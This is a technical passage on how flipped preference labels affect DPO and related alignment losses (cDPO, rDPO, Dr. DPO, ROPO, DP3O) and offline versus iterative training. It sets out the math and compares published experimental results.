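This also accounts for the shape of the curve in the T5 experiment. Take two answers that the reference model finds equally probable, with one clearly better, so that $p=1$. With plenty of labels, DPO's best margin is $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. At $\beta=0.5$ the trained policy then prefers the better answer with these probabilities:

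| Flip rate | Optimal margin | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 99% |
| 20% | 1.39 | 94% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 69% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

The first step in the table brings a drop of 5 points and the last a drop of 19. A real policy chooses among far more than two answers, so the match with the measured drops is only rough, but their growing size needs no special explanation.

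With few labels, chance matters as well. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by a margin proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, and random variation in the count can hide it. Identifying the better answer with the same certainty as without flips takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. That is 2.8 times at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

All of this assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. Suppose only 10% of labels are wrong overall, but annotators choose the worse answer in most pairs where it sounds more confident. Then $\varepsilon$ exceeds one half for those pairs, so a model trained on the data learns to prefer the worse answer in them, and adding more labels of the same kind makes this error more certain.

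### What limited training does with noisy labels

The counting argument depends on the network treating similar pairs alike instead of memorising each label. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses training that stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its initial value. Fine-tuning usually stops early to avoid overfitting, so this analysis is closer to practice than one of the final optimum. The theory covers DPO, IPO and SLiC.

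Its setting is much simpler than ordinary dialogue. Every prompt has the same two possible answers, each one token long, and the network turns each prompt into a vector of $d$ numbers. Prompts with one correct answer form a cluster of vectors around one direction, and prompts with the other form a cluster around another. A number $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. If the two directions are far enough apart and the dataset has $N$ prompts, then with high probability

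$$\text{error}\le c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big)\qquad\text{whenever}\qquad \varepsilon\le\frac12-O\!\Big(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\Big).$$

The error is the share of new prompts on which the margin has the wrong sign, and $c$ is a constant. Flipped labels hardly affect the error as long as the flip rate stays within the limit on the right. That limit approaches 50% as the dataset grows, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 prompts shrinks the gap nearly eightfold. If the clusters are loose, the number of prompts needed grows at least in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors, which includes the factor from the counting argument.

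Im and Li checked the pattern on artificial vectors and then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two of Anthropic's evaluation datasets, which test for particular attitudes. The model's average vectors for the two kinds of statement were 18.3 apart for "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals between agents that can't communicate) and 5.1 apart for "desire to remove safety precautions". As the flip rate rose, accuracy on the first dataset held up longer, while accuracy on the second soon began to fall almost linearly towards chance. The instruction-tuned version separated the two kinds of statement better in both datasets and was more robust to noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worse on both counts.

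The same flip rate does less harm when the model already represents the relevant distinction clearly. Im and Li suggest measuring this separation before training and choosing a noise-robust loss if it is small. Their theory predicts how accurately the margin ranks two given answers, but it gives little information about the quality of the text the trained policy generates.

### cDPO and rDPO: losses that use the flip rate

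Label smoothing is an older remedy from classification that treats each label as probably right instead of certainly right. Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed a version for DPO in 2023 called conservative DPO, or cDPO. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare it with a loss of their own, rDPO. If $m$ is the margin of the recorded choice and $L(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$ is the ordinary DPO loss, the two are

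$$L_{\mathrm{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)+\varepsilon\,L(-m),\qquad L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m)-\varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The cDPO and rDPO formulas differ in a sign and a denominator but have opposite effects. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, cDPO gives the recorded order a weight of 0.8 and the reverse order a weight of 0.2. rDPO gives them weights of 1.33 and $-0.33$, so it subtracts part of the loss the reversed label would produce.

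To see why the subtraction works, suppose the correct order has loss $L$ and the reverse order has loss $L'$. With probability 0.8 the recorded label is correct, and rDPO computes $1.33L-0.33L'$. With probability 0.2 the label is flipped, and rDPO computes $1.33L'-0.33L$. The average contains $L$ exactly once, because $0.8\times1.33-0.2\times0.33=1$, and $L'$ not at all, because $-0.8\times0.33+0.2\times1.33=0$. In general,

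$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\mathrm{rDPO}}]=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L+\frac{-\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{1-2\varepsilon}\,L'=L.$$

Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. On average, rDPO on flipped labels equals DPO on clean ones.

cDPO has no such property, and as a correction for flips it goes the wrong way. Its best margin satisfies $\sigma(m)=(1-2\varepsilon)\tilde p+\varepsilon$, which repeats the shrinking that the flips have already caused. In the freezer example with a true preference of 90% and a flip rate of 20%, the labels show 74%, cDPO fits 64%, and rDPO recovers 90%. What cDPO does provide is protection from overconfidence. For a pair with one label, its best margin at $\varepsilon=0.2$ is a finite 1.39, where DPO's is infinite.

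On that point rDPO is worse than DPO. The subtracted term grows with the margin $m$, so the rDPO loss for a single label falls below zero and has no lower limit. Its variance across possible flips is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)m^2/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. At a margin of 2, this is 1.8 when the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is 20% and 24 when it is 40%. The errors therefore cancel only over many similar pairs.

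Chowdhury and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified class of policies, provided the reference model's answers cover the relevant differences well. Under this guarantee, rDPO needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. The proof assumes the flip rate is known, but in practice a developer has to try several values and compare the results on held-out pairs. Those pairs contain flips too. If the noise is uniform, the flips shrink the differences between the candidates' average scores but don't change their ranking.

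Setting the rate too high is riskier than setting it too low. Suppose every careful annotator would prefer the same answer, the true flip rate is 10%, and the developer sets 20%. rDPO's target preference is then $(0.9-0.2)/0.6$, or 117%. No finite margin can reach that, so the loss pushes the rejected answer's probability to zero. If the developer sets 5%, rDPO corrects for only part of the noise.

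### Dr. DPO and ROPO: losses that use the policy's own ranking

A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can instead reduce the influence of labels that contradict the policy. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, do this with Dr. DPO, which replaces the average loss with

$$L_{\mathrm{Dr.\,DPO}}=-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}\big].$$

The name refers to distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to withstand changes in how the data is weighted, usually by training for the least favourable weighting. Wu and colleagues' loss gives more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks as labelled, so it uses the most favourable weighting, although they present it as using the least favourable. The second constant $\beta'$ controls how strongly the loss favours these pairs, and with a very large $\beta'$ the loss is effectively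 ordinary DPO.

The gradient multiplies the DPO weight $\sigma(-m)$ of a pair with margin $m$ by a factor proportional to $\sigma(m)^{1/\beta'}$. If a well-trained policy gives a mislabeled pair a margin of $-2$ and a correctly labeled pair a margin of 2, both pairs get the same weight at the default $\beta'=1$, whereas DPO gives the mislabeled pair 7.4 times as much weight as the correct one.

ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, adds a term to the DPO loss for the same purpose. The term is $\sigma(-m)$, the probability that the policy gives to the opposite of the recorded label. Averaging it over random flips gives

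$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(m)=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m).$$

Flipping labels at any uniform rate below one half rescales this term and adds a constant without moving its minimum, so the term tolerates such flips even when the rate is unknown. But if only 55% of annotators prefer one answer, the term is still lowest when the policy prefers that answer with certainty. Dr. DPO has the same weakness at $\beta'=1$, because the average of $\sigma(m)$ is highest where the average of $\sigma(-m)$ is lowest. ROPO keeps some of the DPO loss to make the policy's preference less extreme. At the usual setting of $\alpha=14$, its loss is about a quarter of the DPO loss plus 3.5 times the new term.

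The next table compares all five losses in the same situation. The policy favours the better answer by a margin of 2 in every pair, all careful annotators would prefer that answer too, and 20% of labels are flipped. A positive number in the last column means training still widens the margin on average.

| Loss | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a wrong label | Average pull towards the better answer |
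|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO, $\varepsilon=0.2$ | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.14 | 0.14 | +0.09 |
| ROPO, $\alpha=14$ | 0.40 | 0.59 | +0.20 |

rDPO makes each wrong label pull harder than DPO does, and compensates by strengthening the more numerous correct labels equally. Its average of 0.12 is what DPO would produce with no flips. Dr. DPO and ROPO mostly weaken the wrong labels. But they recognise a wrong label only by its disagreement with the policy, and a correct label that the policy most needs to learn from disagrees with it too. If the starting policy is confidently wrong about a subject, both methods will be slow to correct it.

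### Finding flipped labels by their loss

ROPO also removes pairs whose labels may be wrong. After a round of training, it drops the fifth of the dataset with the highest loss, a common method in image classification, where wrong labels tend to be harder to fit. DPO's loss is a poor way to find flipped pairs. When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries with some flipped labels, flipped pairs made up about 34% of the highest-loss fifth under DPO, compared with 60% under ROPO.

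Whether 34% is better than chance depends on the flip rate. If 20% of all labels were flipped, about 20% of the pairs in a random fifth would be flipped, so sorting by DPO loss would beat chance but still discard about two good pairs for every bad one. If 40% were flipped, sorting by loss would do worse than chance.

Liang and colleagues explain the difficulty by bounding how close the policy must be to its optimum before the DPO loss is reliably higher for a flipped pair than for a correct one. If 30% of labels are flipped and careful annotators split 60–40 on both pairs, the policy's predicted preference must be within 4 percentage points of the optimum for DPO, compared with 50 points for ROPO's added term. Training longer doesn't solve the problem for DPO, because the losses of flipped and correct pairs grew more alike over time.

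Removing a pair also removes its prompt, which may be one of the few on its subject. ROPO therefore has the policy generate three new answers to each removed prompt, treats the original answers as better than the new ones, and adds the resulting pair with the lowest loss. Some of the training text thus comes from the current policy, so ROPO isn't purely offline. Its assumption that the original answers are better will fail once the policy generates better answers than those in the dataset.

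### Results with injected flips

The tests of these losses date from 2024 and use GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so the absolute scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons between losses are more informative, but their results depend heavily on the task.

rDPO did best on an easy one. Chowdhury and colleagues had GPT-2-large complete film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the gold reward model, with higher scores for positive reviews. They kept only pairs with a clear gap in sentiment, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 steps, rDPO scored 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. DPO with flipped labels scored 0.88 after dipping to 0.72 along the way. SLiC reached 0.90, cDPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. IPO's finite target gave no advantage here.

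Anthropic's dialogues are harder, since helpfulness depends on more than tone. Wu and colleagues flipped labels in this dataset, trained Pythia-2.8B, and measured how often the implicit reward ranked held-out pairs as labelled:

| Labels flipped | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63% | 64.37% | 66.22% |
| 10% | 62.27% | 62.72% | 65.38% |
| 20% | 61.28% | 62.53% | 64.19% |
| 30% | 58.54% | 60.56% | 62.65% |
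| 40% | 55.23% | 57.11% | 58.83% |

DPO lost 2.4 points as the flip rate rose from 0 to 20% and another 6.1 as it rose to 40%, so the decline accelerated, as it did with T5. cDPO hardly differed from DPO, scoring 63.48% without flips and 55.31% with 40% flipped. Dr. DPO was best at every noise level, but it too lost more than 7 points. It led even without added flips, so resistance to them explains only part of its advantage. Wu and colleagues attribute its lead on the unflipped data to errors already in the labels.

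Those existing errors also make the final error rate differ from the flip rate. If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and an experimenter flips 40% of all labels at random, some flips correct errors, and 45% of the labels end up wrong. The correct $\varepsilon$ in rDPO's formula would then be 0.45. The held-out labels contain errors as well, which pulls all the measured accuracies towards 50%.

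GPT-4 compared each model's generated answers with the chosen answers in the dataset. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% with no flipped labels to 49.0% with 40% flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. The size of Dr. DPO's lead at 40% is doubtful, because there is no clear reason why flipping labels should improve a model whose ranking accuracy falls by 7 points. In a separate test on film reviews, Wu and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ couldn't restore DPO's clean-data performance at 40% flips, so neither tightening nor loosening the KL penalty has worked.

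ROPO has the largest reported gains. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries and asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the chosen ones. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, DPO's win rate fell from 63.0% to 49.6%, rDPO's from 62.4% to 52.6%, and ROPO's from 79.0% to 75.8%. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass over the data to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. The paper's cDPO scores are hard to interpret because its appendix prints the two weights in reverse order, which would train the policy towards the rejected answers.

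Not all of ROPO's lead comes from handling the added noise, since it was already 16 points ahead of DPO on the summaries before any labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence of errors in the original data, but new answers from the policy could also explain it. They tested the contribution of each part on UltraFeedback, comparing Mistral-7B's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO won 82.7% of comparisons. The new loss raised this to 86.3%, adding filtering raised it to 88.1%, and also adding new answers lowered it to 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but the loss contributes about twice as much here. With no added flips, the new loss alone won 89.2%, below DPO's 90.6%, so tolerance of noise slightly reduced performance on better labels.

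Chowdhury and colleagues also tested online training in the film-review experiment. They trained a reward model on the same data, with 40% of the labels flipped, and then ran PPO, which scored 0.78, compared with DPO's 0.88. Applying rDPO's correction to the reward model raised PPO's score to 0.94. This early comparison used one small task with fixed training lengths, so it doesn't establish that PPO handles flips worse in general. But it goes against the simple expectation that a reward model will average out label errors before they reach the policy.

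## Offline and iterative training on the same labels

If a reward model filters out label errors before they reach the policy, flipped labels should hurt offline DPO more than iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on the same comparisons, starting from the same model. With 30% of labels flipped, iterative DPO was still ahead, but both methods improved the model only about half as much as they had with unflipped labels. With 45% flipped, offline DPO learned almost nothing, and iterative DPO left the model far worse than before training.

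### Two methods, one set of comparisons

Zhang and colleagues took 4,700 training prompts and 2,500 test prompts from the single-turn part of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. A gold reward model based on Mistral-7B-Instruct relabelled the pairs of answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, so the answer with the lower gold reward sometimes won, as it would with human annotators. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

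Offline DPO made one pass over the relabelled pairs with $\beta=0.05$, or about 73 updates in batches of 64. Iterative DPO first trained a reward model, also built from the fine-tuned Pythia, on the same pairs. It then ran three rounds, each using a third of the prompts and training on the best and worst of eight new answers to each prompt. Both policies therefore received about the same number of updates, but iterative DPO took 2.67 hours and offline DPO took 0.92 hours.

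The gold reward model then compared each policy's answers to the test prompts with the starting policy's answers and with the dataset's chosen answers. The table gives the average of the two win rates, in per cent:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative, round 1 | Iterative, round 2 | Iterative, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 41.2 | 61.8 | 72.7 |
| 30% | 49.1 | 40.9 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
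| 45% | 37.6 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

An unchanged policy would score roughly 37%, because it would win half of its comparisons with the starting policy and perhaps 23% of those with the chosen answers. The 23% estimate is the nearly unchanged offline policy's win rate against the chosen answers at 45% flips.

Iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO shrank from 9.4 points on unflipped labels to 5.3 points at 30% flips. Offline DPO raised the average gold reward by 1.22 on unflipped labels and by 0.66 at 30% flips, so it kept 54% of its gain. Iterative DPO's gain fell from 1.71 to 0.82, so it kept 48%. In this experiment, using a reward model gave a better policy at moderate noise but didn't make training less sensitive to noise.

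The flip rates also understate how noisy the labels were. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the unflipped labels already contradicted the gold model's ranking, because they followed Bradley-Terry probabilities. Flipping 30% of these labels at random raises that share to 42%. Flipping 45%, as in the bottom row of the table, raises it to 48%, which makes the labels very close to random.

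### Why iterative DPO collapsed

By the counting argument for random flips, identifying the better answer takes about 100 times as many labels when 45% of them are flipped. The 4,700 labels are therefore worth about 47 unflipped ones, which is very little to train a reward model on. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the next step, in which iterative DPO turns the inaccurate model's predictions into hard labels. Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 52% chance of being preferred. If DPO trained towards that probability, the best policy would shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 5 at $\beta=0.05$. Iterative DPO records only which answer won, and training on that hard label puts no limit on the factor.

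This probably isn't the whole explanation. After a first round of about 24 updates, the policy won 24% of its comparisons with the starting policy, and its gold reward fell by 1.21. The same number of updates with unflipped labels raised the gold reward by only 0.16. If the reward model had picked its winners at random, the new pairs would have pulled the policy in no consistent direction, and it should have stayed near its starting point, as the offline policy did.

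The reward model's errors therefore seem to have been systematic. In offline DPO, random flips are independent, so wrong labels on similar pairs largely cancel out. A reward model, however, condenses all the labels into one scoring function. If chance patterns in the flips lead it to give vague answers high scores, it does so on every prompt, and the errors no longer cancel out. Picking the best and worst of eight answers makes this worse because it selects the pair with the largest score gap, where any such bias is also largest. Most features that a reward model could learn by chance are unrelated to quality, and optimizing a policy hard for one of them usually makes its text worse.

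Iterative DPO fits the reward model once and then reuses it, so the later rounds repeat the mistake. The win rate against the starting policy fell from 24% after the first round to 19% after the second and 17% after the third. By then, the gold reward was 1.50 below its starting value, a drop almost as large as the gain from three rounds on unflipped labels. Zhang and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary across repeated runs. A different draw of flips might have produced a reward model with a less harmful bias, so the 11.3% figure shows how much harm is possible but may not be typical.

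### Memorising random labels

The win rates measure the final policy. To see how meaningless labels affect each kind of model, Zhang and colleagues labeled every training pair by coin toss and left the validation labels unchanged. They trained two copies of the same fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on these pairs, one with the DPO loss and the other as a reward model with a linear scoring layer. Both made three passes over the data in batches of 64, with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and several values of $\beta$.

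At every $\beta$, DPO's training loss fell close to zero, which means the policy had memorised nearly all of the random labels. Its validation loss rose substantially. The reward model's training and validation losses both stayed near 0.69, the value for pure guessing. This result is the study's most direct support for the idea that DPO fits label errors that a reward model resists.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the last layer. The network turns the text into a vector of 2,048 numbers. A reward model takes a weighted sum of these numbers, so its last layer has about 2,000 weights and gives one score for the whole answer. A language model's last layer computes a score for each of the 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary, which takes about 103 million weights. Its implicit reward is $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios for each token of the answer.

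With hundreds of terms, the policy has many ways to fit an arbitrary label. For example, it can make a rare word in the recorded winner slightly more probable without changing how it treats any other answer. Zhang and colleagues describe the log-ratios as independent for every token and position. This overstates the policy's freedom, because the same weights produce the scores at every position.

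How far the result generalises depends on which parts of the networks could change. The appendix describing the test doesn't specify whether training updated the shared network or only the last layer, and doesn't give the number of pairs.

If the shared network was frozen, the reward model had about 2,000 adjustable weights. A linear classifier can usually fit random labels on up to about twice as many examples as it has weights, so this one would reach its limit at around 4,000 pairs. Its small number of weights would then explain its failure to memorise, and the result would be weak evidence about ordinary reward models, for which developers usually train the whole network.

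If the whole network was trainable, training could adjust more than a billion shared weights in both models, so the size of the last layer can't by itself explain why only one of them memorised. The difference would have to come from how fast each loss fits labels under these settings. Three passes would be about 220 updates on the 4,700 pairs of the main experiment but about 8,000 on the full Anthropic dataset, and a reward model that hasn't memorised anything after 220 updates might well do so after 8,000. InstructGPT's reward model at first overfitted within a single pass, so not all reward models are resistant to overfitting.

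The scale of the rewards also matters, but it is unlikely to explain on its own why the reward model didn't memorise the labels. At $\beta=0.05$, the reward model's two scores must differ by about 60 before the predicted probability of a label reaches 95%. A sum of hundreds of log-ratios can reach that gap much more easily than the output of one new linear layer. But Zhang and colleagues also ran the reward model at $\beta=1$, where a gap of 3 is enough, and it still didn't memorise them.

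The test also does not show that memorisation caused offline DPO's losses in the main experiment, where DPO made one pass at a tenth of the test's learning rate and each label contributed to a single update. The fall from 63.3% to 37.6% would be expected if the labels simply provided less and less signal.

### DP3O: keeping the reward model's doubt

Zhang and colleagues propose a method that uses a reward model but generates no new answers. They call it DP3O, for distilled preference probability policy optimization. It first trains a reward model on the preference pairs, as iterative DPO does. The reward model then gives each recorded choice a probability $\hat p$ of being right, and the policy trains towards a mixture of that probability and the label itself:

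$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DP3O}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[q\log\sigma(m)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)\big],\qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p.$$

Here $m$ is the margin of the recorded choice. At $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary DPO, and at $\alpha=0$ the recorded label matters only through the reward model. The weight on a pair is $q-\sigma(m)$, compared with $1-\sigma(m)$ in DPO. If $q$ is below one, the best margin is finite, and if $q$ is below one half, training favours the answer labelled as worse.

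Suppose the policy prefers the minus-18 answer to the freezer question by a margin of 2, but the label wrongly marks the zero-degree answer as better. DPO gives this label a weight of 0.88. If the reward model gives the label a 10% chance of being right and $\alpha$ is 0.2, then $q$ is 0.28 and the weight is 0.16. If the reward model is uninformative and puts every probability at 50%, $q$ is 0.6 for every label. Each label then has only a weak effect, and the effects of random labels cancel. DP3O can therefore tolerate a poor reward model better than iterative DPO does.

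The scores are consistent with that explanation. The table compares DP3O with the other methods on the same pairs and includes d-DPO, which trains the policy's margins to match the reward model's score gaps. Zhang and colleagues set the flip rate in cDPO and rDPO to 30% throughout.

| Method | 0% flipped | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| cDPO | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
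| rDPO | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| d-DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

DP3O beat every other offline method at each flip rate. At 30%, it also beat iterative DPO by about 5 points, while rDPO and d-DPO each beat iterative DPO by less than a point. A developer with moderately noisy labels could therefore match iterative DPO's result here without generating new answers. At 45%, DP3O's policy won only 54% of its comparisons with the starting policy, so no method gained much from those labels.

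Zhang and colleagues prove that training towards the true preference probabilities gives a loss with less random variation than training on single labels. A learned reward model only estimates those probabilities, and its errors add a bias that plain DPO doesn't have, so whether DP3O helps depends on the reward model. In their tests on unflipped labels, every value of $\alpha$ below 1 beat $\alpha=1$. Taking the probabilities from a policy's implicit reward worked less well than taking them from a separate reward model.

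The gains were smaller on larger models. Training on UltraFeedback raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers, to 17.6% with DP3O, 16.6% with d-DPO and 15.1% with DPO. With Llama-3-8B, DP3O scored 19.3% and DPO 18.2%, but DPO was slightly ahead when the win rate wasn't corrected for length. These runs used the dataset's unaltered labels, so they don't test resistance to added noise.

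Another experiment suggests that a source of labels should not be judged by its accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the source of true preferences and tried three models as the source of DP3O's probabilities, with $\alpha=0$. The trained reward model predicted 82% of preferences correctly, and the policy trained with it beat the reference policy 77% of the time. A small language model that was only prompted to choose predicted 52% correctly, yet the policy trained with it won 70% of comparisons. A judge barely better than chance on pairs from the dataset can apparently still improve the policy, whereas iterative DPO's reward model was harmful at 45% flips.

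### What fresh answers contribute and what the reward model contributes

Iterative DPO differs from offline DPO in two ways: it trains on the policy's own recent answers, and a separate reward model labels them. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by running iterative DPO with the policy's implicit reward as the judge. They also combined iterative training with DP3O's soft labels. Together with the offline runs, this gives most of a grid, with average win rates on unflipped labels:

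| Source of the preferences | Dataset's answers | Policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3 (DPO) | 66.8 |
| Reward model, hard labels | not tested | 72.7 (iterative DPO) |
| Reward model, soft labels | 68.0 (DP3O) | 74.3 |

Switching from the dataset's answers to the policy's own added 3.5 points without a reward model and 6.3 points with a reward model and soft labels. Adding the reward model with soft labels added 4.7 points on the dataset's answers and 7.5 on the policy's own. Each change helps more when the other is present, so there is no single correct way to divide the total gain between them. Zhang and colleagues call the reward model a key factor, and these results support that, but also a comparable role for the policy's own answers.

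Other experiments found a larger role for fresh answers. Lanchantin and colleagues labeled answers with the same existing reward model in every variant, so differences in the results couldn't come from the labeler. Offline training, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered all the prompts before training began, raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%. Updating the copy of the model that writes the answers after every training step raised the win rate to 83.1%, and updating it every ten steps gave 81.6%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it was also large with GPT-4o as a second judge, which gave win rates of 38.3% for offline training and 60.1% with fresh answers. On mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers and labels are almost always right, offline DPO solved 53.7% of the MATH-500 test set and fully online DPO solved 58.7%. Fresh answers can therefore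 help even when there is almost no label noise to correct.

Tang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 with a different method. They relabelled four datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model and trained 770-million-parameter T5 policies with the IPO loss, offline and online. For online training, they trained a separate preference model on the relabelled pairs. At the same distance from the starting model, the online policies generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets.

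To find out why, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. Without shuffling, this would have reproduced the online run exactly. With shuffling, the offline policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. It fell behind the online policy even though a separate judge, the learned preference model, had labelled its pairs. It lacked answers that matched its own behaviour at each point in training. Light shuffling did no harm, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues, who found that training can use answers the policy generated a few steps earlier.

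Better answers did not make up for the mismatch either. When Tang and colleagues replaced the dataset's answers with answers from a fully trained online policy, offline training barely improved on the starting model, although the new answers were far better than anything the starting model wrote. Offline training did better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Timing may matter less at larger scale, however, because the shuffled data closed more of the gap for larger policies on two of the three tasks tested.

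In the same experiments, offline policies learned to rank 60–70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy and win rate were hardly related. The chosen answers became less probable in these runs, as in the overoptimization experiments, so a policy could rank two given answers well while shifting probability to text that nobody had compared. Online training uses answers that the current policy is likely to write, so its updates directly change how probable those answers are.

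*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that fresh answers have no value in themselves, because their labels come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Sampling can't create information about human preferences that the comparisons didn't contain, but training can still fail to use the information it has. In the paper's experiments on summarising Reddit posts with Pythia, online DPO did clearly better than offline DPO with the same loss, settings and number of updates. For each prompt in online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries, and the reward model picked the best and the worst.

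When Swamy and colleagues built the offline dataset from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge, offline DPO did about as well as one round of online DPO from the same starting point. With answers from that policy, replacing the original labels with a reward model's labels gave no clear advantage. A further online round still improved the finished offline policy, with no new preference labels. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely changed the win rate.

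The evidence that fresh answers help comes from several laboratories and models of different sizes, but the evidence that a separate reward model by itself improves the final policy comes mostly from one small experiment. With noisy labels, though, the reward model matters more, because it determines what the policy learns from the fresh answers. None of these other experiments flipped labels, so the collapse at 45% is the only example here of training with a nearly useless reward model.

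### Why a reward model ranks answers better than a policy

On unflipped labels, separate reward models consistently rank answers better than the implicit rewards of policies trained on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues had both pick the best and worst answers from sets of 2 to 16, and the reward model was more accurate at every set size. Swamy and colleagues found a similar ranking on held-out comparisons. A reward summed over tokens did worse than a single score for the whole answer, and measuring the summed reward relative to a reference model, as DPO does, made it worse still.

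Zhang and colleagues also report that their reward model's probabilities were closer to the true ones than the policy's were. This comparison is less secure. The formula they print for the policy's probabilities at that point leaves out $\beta$. If their calculation left it out too, the policy's log-odds would be 20 times too large at $\beta=0.05$, which alone would make it look overconfident without changing its rankings. The reward model's learning rate was also ten times the policy's.

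Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage route end at the same policy if the reward models and policies can express the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. They suggest that the two differ in practice because judging is easier to learn than writing. Recognising a good summary may take a much simpler rule than producing one, and neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples. If a reward model learns the simple rule first, reinforcement learning has to consider only the policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline training searches among all policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the policy's best summaries nearly as well as one of equal size. They present this explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

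In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute one version of this explanation, that an implicit reward ranks poorly because the policy must learn to write correct answers before it can recognise them. They prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 1, the limit is about 22,000. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy could rank perfectly and still write one only about once in 45 million attempts.

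They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard. Pythia-1B's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but the policy never produced a correct cycle when asked for one. So a model can learn to rank answers without learning to write them. The result is an extreme example of the pattern Tang and colleagues found, in which an offline policy ranks well but writes badly. It doesn't rule out Swamy and colleagues' argument about which policies training has to search.

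Both kinds of model fitted the cycle training set perfectly, so a reward model with a single linear scoring layer can fit all of its training pairs when they follow a rule. It may still be slow to memorise labels that follow no rule, such as those in the random-label test.

Razin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how one training pair changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They assume that the network's internal vectors $h$ stay fixed and only the last layer learns. For a reward model, one update with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the score by

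$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle,$$

where $g$ is the usual weight, large when the model disagrees with the label. The score rises if the new answer's vector is more closely aligned with the chosen answer's vector than with the rejected one's. These vectors largely reflect meaning, so a comparison about one wording carries over to others.

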